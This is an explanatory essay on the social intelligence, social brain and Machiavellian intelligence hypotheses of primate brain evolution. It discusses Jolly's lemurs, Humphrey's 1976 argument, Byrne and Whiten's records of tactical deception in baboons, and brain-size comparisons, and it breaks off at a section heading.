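# The social brain and Machiavellian intelligence hypotheses on the origins of general intelligence

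## What would it mean for intelligence to have evolved for social life?

The social intelligence hypothesis is the claim that primates, and humans above all, became intelligent mainly because they live with one another. An animal in a lasting group competes, forms alliances and cooperates with its companions, and learns from them. Supporters think these demands did more than the physical environment to favour clever animals. Until the 1980s most researchers assumed instead that intelligence evolved for finding food and avoiding danger, and that complex societies were a by-product.

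Both views are meant to explain why some animals have a brain that uses so much energy. The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but accounts for 20–25% of its resting energy use, according to Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022) in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the share at 3–4% in most mammals and about 8% in monkeys and apes. The share is far higher in human children than in adults. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) used brain scans to calculate how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. At its childhood peak, this equals 66% of the body's resting metabolism, or 43% of the child's total daily energy needs. They also found that children's bodies grow most slowly when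 their brains use the most glucose.

An animal cannot switch its brain off to save energy in a bad season, because interrupting the energy supply damages the tissue. Large-brained mammals and birds also mature later and breed less often than their smaller-brained relatives, a serious evolutionary handicap. Yet brain size varies almost a thousand-fold across the primates (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021, *Why big brains?*), so the large-brained species must have gained something that made up for these disadvantages.

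### Selection pressures and later uses

A selection pressure is a feature of an animal's circumstances that makes individuals with more of some heritable trait leave more surviving offspring than those with less. Suppose that monkeys who remember which companions helped them in past fights raise more young, that their offspring partly inherit this kind of memory, and that it requires extra brain tissue. Group life is then a selection pressure for larger brains, provided the memory adds more surviving young than are lost to the demands of growing and maintaining the extra tissue.

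A trait may now do something quite different from what made selection favour it. Warm-bloodedness is an example. *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring* (Max Planck Institute for Animal Behavior, 2025) found that vertebrates with warmer bodies can generally support larger brains. But warm-bloodedness presumably arose for other reasons, such as letting early mammals stay active at night, and large brains became possible only afterwards.

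The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar and the biologist Susanne Shultz argue in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) that animals very probably use the same mental processes to solve social and practical problems. An animal that can hold back an impulse can wait for its group to move on, and presumably can also leave a fruit until it ripens. Watching it do both doesn't indicate which use came first.

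### Two senses of general intelligence

General intelligence is an ability that helps solve many kinds of problems. Psychologists call such abilities domain-general, as opposed to domain-specific. Birds that store food, for example, have exceptional spatial memory for finding it again, but this ability is domain-specific because it does not make them better at other tasks.

Researchers look for general intelligence in patterns of variation at two levels, which Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) call *g* and *G* in *The evolution of general intelligence*. Small *g* concerns differences among individuals of one species. People who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on spatial and numerical tests, and a statistical technique called factor analysis can express this shared tendency as a single dimension. In humans, this dimension typically accounts for around 40% of the variation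 in test performance. Capital *G* concerns differences among species. It exists if the species that are better than others at, say, learning a new rule also tend to be better at using tools and inventing ways to get food.

*g* is a dimension along which people differ, and no study of a single person could have revealed it. Evidence for *g* is therefore not evidence that each person has a general problem-solving mechanism whose evolution needs explaining, as the psychologists Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan showed in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (2006). Differences in birth weight, similarly, may lie behind many later differences among people, in health, athletic ability and chances of survival. If nobody could weigh babies, a statistician could still infer a common factor from those later differences, but it would be a mistake to conclude that each person contains a birth-weight mechanism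 that produces health and athletic ability.

So *g* and *G* need not go together. If some monkeys in a species were better fed as infants and now do better at everything, that species has a *g*. It may still differ from its relatives only in scattered specialities, with better spatial memory than one and worse hearing than another, so that the species have no overall ranking. Burkart and colleagues describe how *G* could also appear without *g*. If each species had all the specialised abilities of the species below it plus a few more, the species would rank in the same order on test after test, though no animal had a general ability. Burkart and colleagues think this unlikely for primates, partly because *G* correlates with brain size. Where studies find *G* without *g*, they suspect that the experimenters tested too few animals.

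Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) are more sceptical of the whole approach. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, they regard general intelligence as a statistical abstraction from which we can infer nothing about how minds evolved. Even if they are wrong, comparisons among species bear on the social intelligence hypothesis much more directly than correlations among human test scores do, because the hypothesis is about abilities that members of a species share and that differ between species.

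### Why researchers measure brains

It is hard to compare the intelligence of species by testing them, because one species may score badly if it is afraid of the apparatus, cares little for the reward or has poor eyesight. Brain size is much easier to measure. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) used measurements of 3,506 individuals from 183 primate species in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. Brain size also seems to track performance. Burkart and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of nine kinds of laboratory task across 24 groups of primates, in which the overall ranking correlated strongly with brain size. But brain size is a rough proxy for intelligence, since sharper senses or finer control of the limbs can also enlarge a brain, as van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*.

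Body size complicates matters. Larger animals have larger brains, but the brain grows more slowly than the body. Biologists describe the relation with a power law:

brain size = *a* × (body size)^*b*

On logarithmic scales this becomes a straight line with slope *b*. Grabowski and colleagues estimated the slope for primates at 0.56, so a species with twice the body size of another should have a brain only about 1.5 times as large.

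Relative brain size is a species' actual brain size divided by the size this line predicts. In an invented example, the line predicts a brain of 20 cubic centimetres for a 1-kilogram primate and 20 × 10^0.56, or about 73, for a 10-kilogram one. If their actual brains are 28 and 102 cubic centimetres, both are 1.4 times the predicted size, so the two species have the same relative brain size. But the larger species has 29 cubic centimetres more brain than predicted, while the smaller has only 8 more.

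In *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (2018), the psychologist Richard Byrne argues that relative brain size mainly measures the burden a brain places on the body. A species with a brain much larger than expected for its body size must have been under selection for brain enlargement, so the ratio is evidence about selection pressures. To measure intellectual power, he would rather count neurons and their connections, because two species with the same ratio can differ hugely in how many extra neurons they have.

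Body size accounts for most of the variation in primate brain size, and hypotheses about diet or social life are attempts to explain the small remainder. Grabowski and colleagues attribute around 80% of the variation to body size on average, and Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, attribute more than 90% to it.

Some researchers prefer to measure the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which accounts for most of the increase in primate brain size. The neocortex ratio is its volume divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. If 68 of the large species' 102 cubic centimetres were neocortex, its ratio would be 68 divided by 34, or 2. An even split would give a ratio of 1.

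Comparisons across species can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose ten species of leaf-eating monkey all have small brains. If all ten inherited both the diet and the brain size from one ancestor, the association may have arisen only once, and the ten species are not ten independent pieces of evidence that leaf-eating goes with small brains. Phylogenetic comparative methods are statistical methods that account for this shared ancestry. In the most common version, a researcher fits a regression line but also supplies the family tree of the species. The model assumes that the longer two species shared a lineage before they split, the more similar their deviations from the line will be, so it gives their resemblance less weight as independent evidence.

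Grabowski and colleagues object that this common version treats adaptation as instantaneous. A lineage that began living in groups only recently may not yet have evolved the brain size that group life favours. Their model therefore lets each lineage evolve gradually towards the brain size that suits its way of life, at a rate they estimate from the data. Neither version can establish causation, because if large brains and large groups evolved together, either could have encouraged the other.

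### The social hypotheses and their rivals

The social intelligence hypothesis comes in three main versions. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which Byrne and Andrew Whiten named in 1988, stresses skill in pursuing one's own advantage within a group, through cooperation as well as deceit. Dunbar's social brain hypothesis ties brain size, especially neocortex size, to the size and complexity of a species' groups. The cultural intelligence hypothesis links social life to intelligence through social learning. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) explain in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* that selection for learning from others should also improve an animal's ability to learn alone.

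The oldest rival explanation is that intelligence evolved for getting food. It is harder to predict when and where fruit will be available than leaves, so a fruit-eater might benefit from a better memory and sense of the seasons. Other foods are hidden or protected, and an animal has to work out how to extract them. Tool use is a closely related explanation, and was long the favourite for human evolution, under the slogan "Man the tool maker". Nicholas Humphrey, one of the founders of the social view, doubted that wild monkeys faced practical problems hard enough to explain their abilities. Byrne, although he helped develop the Machiavellian hypothesis, observes that great apes stand out from monkeys in technical skill but not in group size.

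Energy supply offers a different sort of rival explanation. Under what Heldstab and colleagues call the Expensive Brain Hypothesis, almost any animal would benefit from a larger brain, but only species that could fuel one evolved it. They could do so by eating a richer and steadier diet, or by using less energy for movement, growth and reproduction. The evidence for such a limit is good. A comparison of 1,104 mammal species found that hibernators, which go months with little or no food, have relatively smaller brains than their non-hibernating relatives. Among birds, migrants have smaller brains than species that stay put. The limit could also help explain why lemurs that live in groups have much smaller brains than monkeys, although they face similar social challenges.

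An energy limit on brain size can coexist with social pressure for a larger brain. Dunbar and Shultz class energy as a constraint, a condition that a species must meet before its brain can grow. They think that group life created the need for a large brain and that some species met the energy constraint through clever foraging. Heldstab and colleagues instead expect selection to favour mainly mental skills that bring in food, because these help to fuel the brain. Social skills would bring in food less often, for instance where high rank gives an animal first access to it. On both accounts large-brained primates should be good foragers, so showing that they are cannot decide between the two.

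### Pressure, generality and separability

"Intelligence evolved for social life" can mean at least three things, and a person may accept one of them while rejecting the others.

One claim, about **pressure**, is that the demands of social life were a main reason selection favoured greater intelligence in primates. To support it, researchers need historical and comparative evidence that brain size or abilities increased with social demands across the primate family tree, and that diet, ancestry and energy supply do not explain the increase equally well.

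A claim about **generality** concerns what the pressure produced. Social life might have built a specialised faculty for keeping track of friends and rivals, of no use for cracking nuts, or it might have built an ability useful for both. To find out, experimenters have to test animals on social and non-social problems and see whether success at one kind goes with success at the other. Good evidence of generality makes the claim about pressure harder to establish. If a larger brain improves every kind of thinking, large-brained species will excel at both foraging and social life, whichever of the two drove the growth in brain size. Byrne acknowledges this difficulty, as do Heldstab and colleagues.

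The last claim is about **separability**, which means whether one ability can be raised, lowered or built without a matching change in another. Some arguments about artificial intelligence infer from the social origins of human intelligence that cooperative skill, the ability to reach outcomes that benefit all parties, cannot be separated from general capability. But traits that evolved together need not stay linked. Mammals may have evolved warm blood because their ancestors foraged at night, yet many mammals that now sleep at night are still warm-blooded. Whether social and general ability can be separated today depends on how present minds and machines work. Like the other two claims, this one needs its own evidence, which has to come from cases in which one ability changes and somebody measures the other.

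## Why did Jolly and Humphrey look to society rather than tools?

The slogan "Man the tool maker" comes from Kenneth Oakley's writing in 1949. On this view, our ancestors lived by making things, the better makers left more children, and complex societies were a by-product of the resulting intelligence.

Michael Chance and Allan Mead proposed something close to the reverse in 1953. Byrne recalls that they were impressed by how male baboons manoeuvre around one another, and suggested that social challenges might select for greater intelligence in general. Later evidence points more towards females. *Primate brain architecture and selection in relation to sex* compared brain parts across species and found that primates with more females in a group have a relatively larger neocortex. It did not find a relatively larger neocortex in species whose males are much bigger than their females, which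 is usually a sign that males fight over mates. This counts only weakly against Chance and Mead, because they were interested in males who get their way by manoeuvring, and a difference in body size mostly reflects fighting by strength.

### Jolly's lemurs

Alison Jolly began, in the early 1960s, by studying how lemurs and their relatives control their hands and learn to choose between objects, as Giacoma recounts in *Laudatio di Alison Jolly* (2012). In 1963 she started watching wild lemurs in Madagascar. The ancestors of lemurs split from those of monkeys and apes about 60 million years ago. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, regard lemurs and their close relatives the lorises as the best living models of the earliest primates.

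Some of the lemurs Jolly studied lived in groups and learned from one another, much as monkeys do, but were poor at handling objects. If technical intelligence had produced primate society, animals without that intelligence should not have formed such societies. In *Understanding lemurs*, Norscia and Palagi (2016) quote her 1966 conclusion that "the rudiments of primate society preceded the growth of primate intelligence". She added that society made this intelligence possible and determined its nature. The Scientist's obituary, *Esteemed Primatologist Dies*, credits her with ranking social behaviour alongside toolmaking and hunting, a weaker claim than she made.

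Jolly also argued, in Giacoma's summary, that animals that perform very differently in laboratory tests often face similar physical problems in the wild, since all of them must find food and escape predators. These shared problems can't explain why their abilities differ.

The lemurs Jolly studied show that primates can live in societies without a monkey's skill with objects. They are weaker evidence about whether social life evolved before that skill, because living lemurs are not the ancestors of monkeys. Group life also seems to have evolved separately in at least two lemur families, so lemur societies were probably not inherited from an ancestor shared with monkeys.

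Lemurs' clumsiness may also come partly from their hands rather than their minds. Fichtel and colleagues note that lemurs have a poor precision grip, although in the team's own tests lemurs lagged behind apes on physical problems while keeping up on social ones. Not all lemurs are clumsy, either. Norscia and Palagi describe how the aye-aye, a lemur with a long, thin middle finger, taps on wood and extracts the insects inside.

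A bigger difficulty is that social lemurs have not become as clever as monkeys. Group life may have been necessary for primate intelligence, but it was evidently not enough. Something else must explain why intelligence grew so much more in monkeys than in lemurs.

### Clever apes with easy lives

Ten years later, Humphrey (1976) reached much the same conclusion by a different argument in *The social function of intellect*. He learned of Jolly's paper only after writing his own, and added a postscript referring readers to it.

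Humphrey begins with a story about Henry Ford, who supposedly sent inspectors to scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never failed. The kingpins, which are part of the steering, always had years of life left, so Ford ordered cheaper ones. Humphrey thinks natural selection limits waste at least as well, so an animal should not have abilities far beyond what its life requires. If apes seem cleverer than they need to be, we have probably misunderstood what they need.

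Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which is a good reason to accept this premise, but the premise has limits. Stout (2018), in *Human Brain Evolution*, recalls that in 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised biologists who assume that selection has optimised every trait. An animal's traits also depend on its ancestry and on how its body develops, and it may put an old trait to a new use. An ability may also be there for emergencies, and an observer who sees an ape getting by without much thought may not have seen it in one.

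Humphrey counts any behaviour based on valid inference from evidence as intelligent, but the puzzle concerns only the higher of the two levels he distinguishes. At the lower level, an animal expects something because it has happened before in similar circumstances. At the higher level, which he calls creative intellect, the animal works out what must follow from a combination of events it has never met. Apes had repeatedly shown creative reasoning in the laboratory, but Humphrey had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of inference to solve a practical problem.

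Humphrey thought apes could get their food without such reasoning, by trial and error or by copying others. The primatologist Geza Teleki tried to fish for termites with a probe, as chimpanzees do. He couldn't predict which probe would work, where to insert it or how to twiddle it, and he learned best by copying an experienced chimpanzee called Leakey. People in northern Zaire bring termites up by beating the mounds with sticks, which sounds like rain. Somebody may have reasoned this out once, but Humphrey thought a lucky accident more likely, and people now learn it from each other. He also suggested that technology can replace intelligence, and that chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania may have less need to be inventive than the baboons nearby because they have a stock of techniques.

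Byrne gives a reason to doubt that copying is so easy. Great apes prepare some foods in many steps, coordinating their two hands, and even separate fingers, to do different jobs. He argues that an ape learning such a routine from a companion has to divide a stream of movement into parts and detect how they are organised. He thinks the same ability helps apes understand social behaviour. If so, foods that are hard to extract or prepare may have favoured an ability that apes then also used to understand each other, the reverse of the order Humphrey proposed.

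Stout adds that the comparative evidence may be lopsided, because researchers have tried many measures of social complexity but far fewer of ecological complexity. When they include how often a species invents new techniques, they do not always find that social complexity is the main driver of brain evolution.

It is also doubtful that wild apes have an easy life. Humphrey had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where they seemed to do little but eat, sleep and play. He writes that their food was easy to harvest, provided they knew where to find it. But he may have missed the lean periods in so short a stay. He reports that chimpanzees become much less sociable in a year of poor harvest, and guesses that they cannot spare the time.

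For humans, Humphrey relied on studies suggesting that Bushmen, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, lived comfortably with little effort. Yet he also says that they remain dependent for nearly 30 years, which is a long time to spend learning an undemanding way of life. He could reply that foragers have to know a great deal but seldom have to reason anything out. That is possible, but his main evidence is that he had not heard of any exceptions.

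### Chess with companions

Humphrey found his answer to the question of where apes and monkeys use their creative intellect at the monkey cages in Madingley, near Cambridge. He already worried about what bare cages do to monkeys because of Helen, a rhesus monkey whose visual cortex had been surgically removed. After years in a small cage she still had no three-dimensional vision, but she recovered it almost perfectly within weeks of her first walks in an open field.

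Humphrey had a colleague whose monkeys lived eight or nine to a cage, with nothing to handle or explore. One day Humphrey realized that they had each other to manipulate and explore, when he saw an infant pestering its mother, two adolescents in a mock battle, and a female trying to sidle up to an old male who was grooming another monkey.

Each member of such a group gains both by keeping the group together and by exploiting and outmanoeuvring its companions. It has to predict what they will do from ambiguous evidence that its own actions keep changing. Humphrey compares this to chess, in which a player must consider several replies to every move. If a monkey has three possible moves and its rival has three replies to each, there are 9 possible outcomes after one exchange, 81 after two and 729 after three. No monkey could have learned the right response to each outcome from experience, so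 Humphrey concludes that social life calls for reasoning in a way that foraging does not.

But a monkey may not need to search the tree. Byrne thinks that good perception and memory, together with fast learning, can account for most social complexity in animals. A monkey that recognises its companions, remembers their ranks and friendships, and keeps track of who has helped it can choose allies well without planning several moves ahead. So social success may also depend largely on knowledge. Humphrey dismissed foraging as an explanation because animals could manage it by learning and imitation, but he did not apply the same test to social life.

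Humphrey still gives tools a role in explaining why societies become complex. He describes the group as a "polytechnic school", where the young can experiment because others protect them, and where they learn techniques from experienced elders. Where this knowledge is valuable, selection favours a longer childhood and older animals who stay in the group. The group then contains infants, adolescents, parents, aunts and grandparents, who all have different interests and quarrel over food and mates. Humphrey thinks technology mattered because animals had to live together to pass it on, and it was living together that required creative intellect.

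### The ratchet and its limits

Humphrey also argues that social problems, unlike practical ones, get harder as animals get cleverer. Success at a practical problem has a limit, just as even Einstein, he remarks, could not score more than 100% at O-level, then an English school exam. If opening a certain nut takes an intelligence of 5 on some invented scale, an animal that scores 6 gets the same nut as one that scores 5, so selection for opening nuts stops raising intelligence at 5. In a contest between two rivals, however, a 6 may regularly beat a 5. If intelligence is heritable and winners have more offspring, the average will rise to 6, and the next animal to gain an advantage will need a 7.

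He calls this a ratchet. It works because an animal's rivals belong to its own breeding group, so the winners' descendants become the next generation's opponents. The argument is valid, but it depends on more intelligent animals having more social success, and on social success leading to more surviving young. A little evidence links intelligence to breeding. Byrne cites a study of Australian magpies in which learning ability correlated with reproductive success. In other species, strength, age or a mother's rank might matter more than intelligence.

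A ratchet that turns in every complex society should also have made all highly social primates clever. The species that Fichtel and colleagues compared do not fit this well:

| Species | Average group size | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Olive baboon | 69 | 167 |
| Chimpanzee | 48 | 368 |
| Long-tailed macaque | 26 | 64 |
| Ruffed lemur | 24 | 32 |
| Ring-tailed lemur | 14 | 23 |
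| Orang-utan | 1.5 | 377 |
| Grey mouse lemur | 1 | 1.6 |

Ruffed lemurs live in groups almost as large as those of long-tailed macaques but have half the brain volume. Orang-utans mostly live alone and have the largest brains in the table. These are raw volumes, so differences in body size explain part of the pattern, and group size is only a rough measure of social complexity. The ratchet also works only among companions who know each other as individuals, which excludes a passing flock of finches. Even so, it seems to have gone much further in some lineages than in others, and it does not explain why on its own.

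Humphrey did expect the race to stop somewhere. He thought the likeliest limit was the time it takes to settle social disputes, because an animal that spends its morning socialising has only the afternoon to find food. If social life takes up a share *s* of the time that would otherwise go to feeding, the animal must gather food faster by a factor of at least

1 / (1 − *s*)

to end up with as much as before. If half the time goes, the factor is 2, as in his own example. *Social Brain Hypothesis*, a study of wild chimpanzees, gives a figure of up to 20% of the day for grooming in primates, with more grooming in larger groups. If all of that came out of feeding time, the factor would be 1.25.

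Humphrey expected complex societies only where better technique greatly increases the food an animal can get. He thought the savanna was such a place for human ancestors but the open sea was not, which left dolphins and whales as an unexplained exception. His view could also explain why some social species have small brains, since better technique may not have brought them enough extra food to make up for the time they spent socializing. But then the food supply limits how far social complexity and intelligence can drive each other up, which gives ecology a large role in a theory meant to reduce it.

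The idea that time limits socialising is also hard to reconcile with Humphrey's account of gorillas. If apes have hours to spare, they can socialise without going hungry. Perhaps foraging takes them little thought but many hours, or is easy in most years and very hard in a few. Humphrey does not say which, and if some years are very hard, practical intelligence might have been useful then. Later researchers built formal models of the ratchet that explicitly include such limits.

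### Gamblers, gardeners and sympathy

If human intelligence evolved for dealing with people, we might expect people to treat other things as though they were people. Humphrey thinks they do, and calls the habit transactional thinking. In a social exchange, each side responds to the other, so persistence or a concession may change the outcome. People expect the same of things that cannot respond. They try to bargain with the weather through prayer and sacrifice. A gambler keeps betting on red because he has already lost on red many times, as if persistence could change where the ball lands.

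He finds the same habit in an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, who asked people to discover a mathematical rule he had fixed in advance. They typically tried to substitute a rule of their own, and one protested that "rules are relative."

Humphrey suggests that agriculture and chemistry may have begun when people misapplied their social intelligence to plants and materials that happened to respond. A gardener waters, feeds and prunes according to how the plants are growing, and their growth depends in turn on what the gardener has done. Humphrey sees a close likeness between this and a simple social relationship, and says the same of a potter with clay or a smelter with ore.

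These examples are suggestive, but each has a simpler explanation. The gambler may believe that red and black must even out over a short run, which is a mistake about chance that involves no social reasoning. The gardener could have learned by trial and error, the way Humphrey supposed chimpanzees learn to fish for termites. Evidence for Humphrey's view would have to show that people make these errors more often when a problem resembles a social exchange.

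Humphrey believed that the same intelligence created kinship systems, myths, philosophy and science. It is general in that people can apply it to anything, but he expected it to work best on things that respond to them. He thought scientists have had to train themselves not to treat nature as if it could respond, and have not always fully succeeded. Newton, for example, was a mystic in his private papers.

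Humphrey also corrected his comparison with chess. A good chess player plays only to win, whereas social animals feel what he called sympathy, a tendency to identify with a partner and to some extent adopt the partner's goals. He thought sympathy was probably adaptive and constrained social thinking, but admitted that nobody had yet worked out its role in detail. His paper therefore does not treat intelligence as only a means of competing, and Byrne and Whiten also gave cooperation a large role when they developed the idea.

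Humphrey doesn't derive sympathy from intelligence either. Sympathy affects what an animal wants, whereas cooperative skill is its ability to achieve things with others. An animal could in principle be good at reaching joint benefits and care little about its partners, or the reverse.

### A test with a social robot

In his postscript, Humphrey asks how to test his theory, which predicts that species with more complex societies should be more intelligent. The apparent exceptions he names are wolves, which are very social but perhaps not clever enough, and orang-utans, which are clever but not very social. He admits that such cases are easy to explain away, because researchers had no agreed measure of social complexity or intelligence.

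Humphrey therefore proposed a laboratory test of social skill. To get what it wanted, the animal would have to adapt to conditions that kept changing, partly because of its own behaviour. Its partner could be a "social robot", a computer-controlled machine programmed to react as a companion might. If he was right, a species' score on this test should also indicate its high-level intelligence.

*Reading wild minds* comes close to this design, with a human in place of the robot. Seven primate species, including chimpanzees and ring-tailed lemurs, played a simple two-player game against a competitive experimenter. Fichtel and colleagues report that species with larger brains did better, but species from larger groups did not. The first result fits Humphrey's guess that social skill also serves as general intelligence, insofar as brain volume measures that intelligence. The second doesn't support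 his view that complex societies produced it, though a study of only seven species could easily miss a real effect of group size.

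## What is Machiavellian about Machiavellian intelligence?

Humphrey had described animals that compete with one another while holding their group together. The later name for this idea, "Machiavellian intelligence", suggests only the competition. It goes back to the primatologist Frans de Waal, who used quotations from Niccolò Machiavelli in *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982) to explain how chimpanzees choose their allies. In 1988 Byrne and Whiten used the comparison as the title of a book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which reprinted the papers of Chance and Mead, Jolly and Humphrey alongside newer work.

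Byrne points out that Machiavelli advised princes to be friendly, cooperative, kind and generous until it no longer benefited them. The hypothesis likewise covers any social skill that benefits an animal or its kin in the long run, and many of Byrne's examples are amicable. Old World monkeys groom unrelated companions, who later help them in fights. When two friends fall out, one of them soon makes a friendly approach, which usually repairs the relationship. But if a high-ranking animal attacks a monkey's relative, the monkey may later attack a lower-ranking relative of the attacker. To do all this, monkeys need to know a lot about who is whose friend or kin, and they learn much of it by listening to other monkeys' quarrels.

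An animal can also exploit others openly. Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018), in *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On*, describe Bobby, a chimpanzee at a Zambian sanctuary that had a juice fountain. The buttons that worked the fountain were three metres away from it, so no chimpanzee could press and drink at the same time. Bobby made two youngsters press the buttons while he drank.

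Monkeys may track favors less carefully than people tend to assume. In an experiment that Hopper and colleagues also describe, wild vervet monkeys learned to take food from personal boxes, which researchers opened by remote control. If monkeys trade grooming for tolerance, a low-ranking female who has just groomed a superior should be more willing to feed beside her. The researchers found no evidence that recent grooming affected the monkeys' decisions. Grooming may still bring benefits over months, but perhaps without the monkeys keeping track of recent favors.

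Psychologists also use "Machiavellianism" for a human personality trait, the ability to set aside conventional morality and emotion in order to manipulate people. Byrne complains that readers confuse this trait with his hypothesis, which concerns who ultimately benefits from a skill. An animal may serve its own long-term interests by being sincerely kind. Byrne also has reservations about the milder label "social intelligence", because it hides the selfish benefit.

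The label also left open what kind of intelligence social life was supposed to produce, so someone can accept "the Machiavellian hypothesis" without taking a side on whether that intelligence is general. According to Hopper and colleagues, Whiten and Byrne found three ideas in Humphrey's essay: that animals in complex societies have mental adaptations for dealing with them, that social complexity selects for general intelligence, and that it selects for social thinking in particular. Most later researchers took up the second idea.

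### The young baboon's scream

Deception became the best-known evidence for the hypothesis because of what Byrne and Whiten saw among baboons. Whiten and Byrne (1988) give one observation in full in *Tactical deception in primates*. A young juvenile approached an adult female who was feeding at a patch of loosened turf. She did not threaten the juvenile, but it screamed. The only adult male in the group came running, the female retreated, and the juvenile took over her food. The same thing happened two minutes later, and again five minutes after that, when the male chased the female for 20 metres and lunged as though to bite her.

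In Byrne's later retelling, the rescuer is the juvenile's mother, who outranks the other monkey. The 1988 article mentions two more records of the same juvenile's screams, so the detail about the mother may come from one of those.

Whiten and Byrne call such behaviour tactical deception. The animal uses an act from its normal repertoire, here a scream for help, so that a familiar companion misreads the situation to the deceiver's benefit. This excludes camouflage and other fixed disguises. The dishonest use also has to be rare, since companions would stop responding to a monkey that screamed every day without needing help. The definition leaves open what the deceiver understands.

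On the mentalistic reading, the juvenile understood what its rescuer would think. This is demanding, because it has to anticipate how the rescuer will interpret the juvenile's encounter with the female. Whiten and Byrne found some support for this reading in the details. In all three records, the juvenile didn't start feeding until the female had gone, and it screamed only when a potential helper was available but out of sight. A helper who could see the encounter would have known that nothing was wrong.

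Byrne now thinks that rapid learning can explain most records of deception. Suppose an adult really threatens a juvenile near some food. The juvenile screams in fright, its mother drives the adult away, and the food is left behind. The next time the juvenile wants an adult's food, it screams. If it tries this while its mother is watching, she stays put, so it soon learns to scream only when she is out of sight. It never needs any idea of what she believes. In a commentary printed with the 1988 article, the sociologist John Baldwin similarly argued that an animal deceives another by accident, gains something, and does it again.

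*Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* points out an intermediate possibility, that an animal might work out what it would do in the other's position without assuming anything about the other's mind.

To tell these readings apart, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in another of the commentaries, proposed looking for variety. If one physical cue always leads to one response, learning is enough to explain it. The mentalistic reading becomes more plausible when an animal responds to many different cues with many different movements, and only the other's state of mind connects them. Whiten and Byrne had a promising case in a female hamadryas baboon who took 20 minutes to shift two metres while seated. She ended up behind a rock, where she groomed a young male. The leader of her unit, who might not have tolerated this, could see her back and the top of her head but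 not her hands. Bennett was not persuaded, because he thought that although she needed to understand lines of sight, this requires no more insight into minds than a hunting animal needs to stay downwind of its prey.

The learning account is less damaging to the Machiavellian hypothesis than it may seem. A juvenile has to know its companions well and learn fast to discover within a few attempts who will defend it, against whom and from where. Selection could favour a larger brain for these abilities. But if the learning account is right, the scream is poor evidence that baboons mentalise, that is, work out what others see, want or believe.

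### Counting deceptions

Since deception is rare, a primatologist may see only a handful of cases and hesitate to publish them. Whiten and Byrne therefore sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists and built a catalogue of 75 records, including a few from earlier publications. They sorted these into thirteen types, such as hiding something from view, leading a rival away from food, and deflecting an attack onto a bystander. The catalogue had examples of all thirteen types from the group of monkeys that includes baboons and macaques, nine from chimpanzees, two from gorillas, and none from lemurs and their relatives.

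Fifty-nine of the questionnaires went to people who studied the baboon and macaque group, and only seven to people who studied lemurs and their relatives. Three of those seven reported seeing no deception. If each of the three had a one-in-five chance of having witnessed a case, the probability that all three would have seen none is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about a half. Their reports are therefore very little evidence that lemurs and their relatives don't deceive.

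Deception records are hard to interpret even for a well-studied species like the chimpanzee. None of the chimpanzee records involved deceiving one animal about an interaction between two others, as the baboon's scream did. Whiten and Byrne wondered whether chimpanzees might be too intelligent to fall for it. If so, a low rate of deception in a species could reflect either poor deceivers or alert victims.

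*Cognitive Evolution in Primates* reports on an enlarged catalogue of deception that allowed adjustments for how much researchers had studied each group. After these adjustments, baboons and especially chimpanzees still showed disproportionately high levels of deception, and lemurs and their relatives still showed none. Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, then compared the records with brain measurements in 18 species (the number comes from National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*). After controlling for observer effort, they found that species with a larger neocortex deceived more often. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor group size had a significant effect.

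Group size did not help to predict deception, even though a baboon in a large troop has more potential victims than a gorilla in a family group. This is a problem for anyone who treats group size as a good measure of social demands. Byrne and Corp suggest instead that the size of the neocortex limits how well a primate can learn in social situations. This is plausible, but it does little to explain why the neocortex became large, since primates could have evolved larger brains for finding fruit and then used them to trick each other.

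Byrne told New Scientist (*Sneakiest primates have biggest brains*, 2004) that he was sure cooperative skill would have shown a similar pattern if researchers could have measured it. "Cooperation and outwitting are not opposed", he said, since both require social subtlety. He may well be right, but the study measured only deception.

A more basic weakness of the records is that they are anecdotes. Roger Thomas's commentary on the 1988 article, *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts*, argued that anecdotes have no place in behavioural science. In one record, a baboon escaped a chase by suddenly staring at the horizon as if it had spotted a predator, though the observers saw nothing there. Thomas replied that the baboon may have seen something they missed, or mistaken a rock for a predator. He also objected to descriptions that assume their conclusion. An observer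 who writes that two chimpanzees were courting "surreptitiously", for example, has already assumed that they were deceiving others.

Whiten and Byrne agreed that no single observation could establish that a species deceives intentionally. They wanted observers to record honest behaviour as well, to show how often an apparent trick happens by chance. In one record, a female baboon groomed a male until he lolled back, then snatched his meat. Whiten and Byrne reasoned that coincidence would be an unlikely explanation if she groomed him that way in only one minute out of a thousand. But primatologists watch animals for many thousands of minutes and write down the striking ones, so their records are bound to include some coincidences.

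Controlling for observer effort doesn't remove this bias, because observers may also differ in what they expect. One observer who reported no deception in lemurs explained that ring-tailed lemurs lacked the intelligence for it. Whiten and Byrne asked whether chimpanzee research attracts scientists who are keen to find cleverness. If observers more readily see deception in animals they think are clever, and those animals have large brains, some of the correlation could come from their expectations.

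### Cooperation gives deceivers something to exploit

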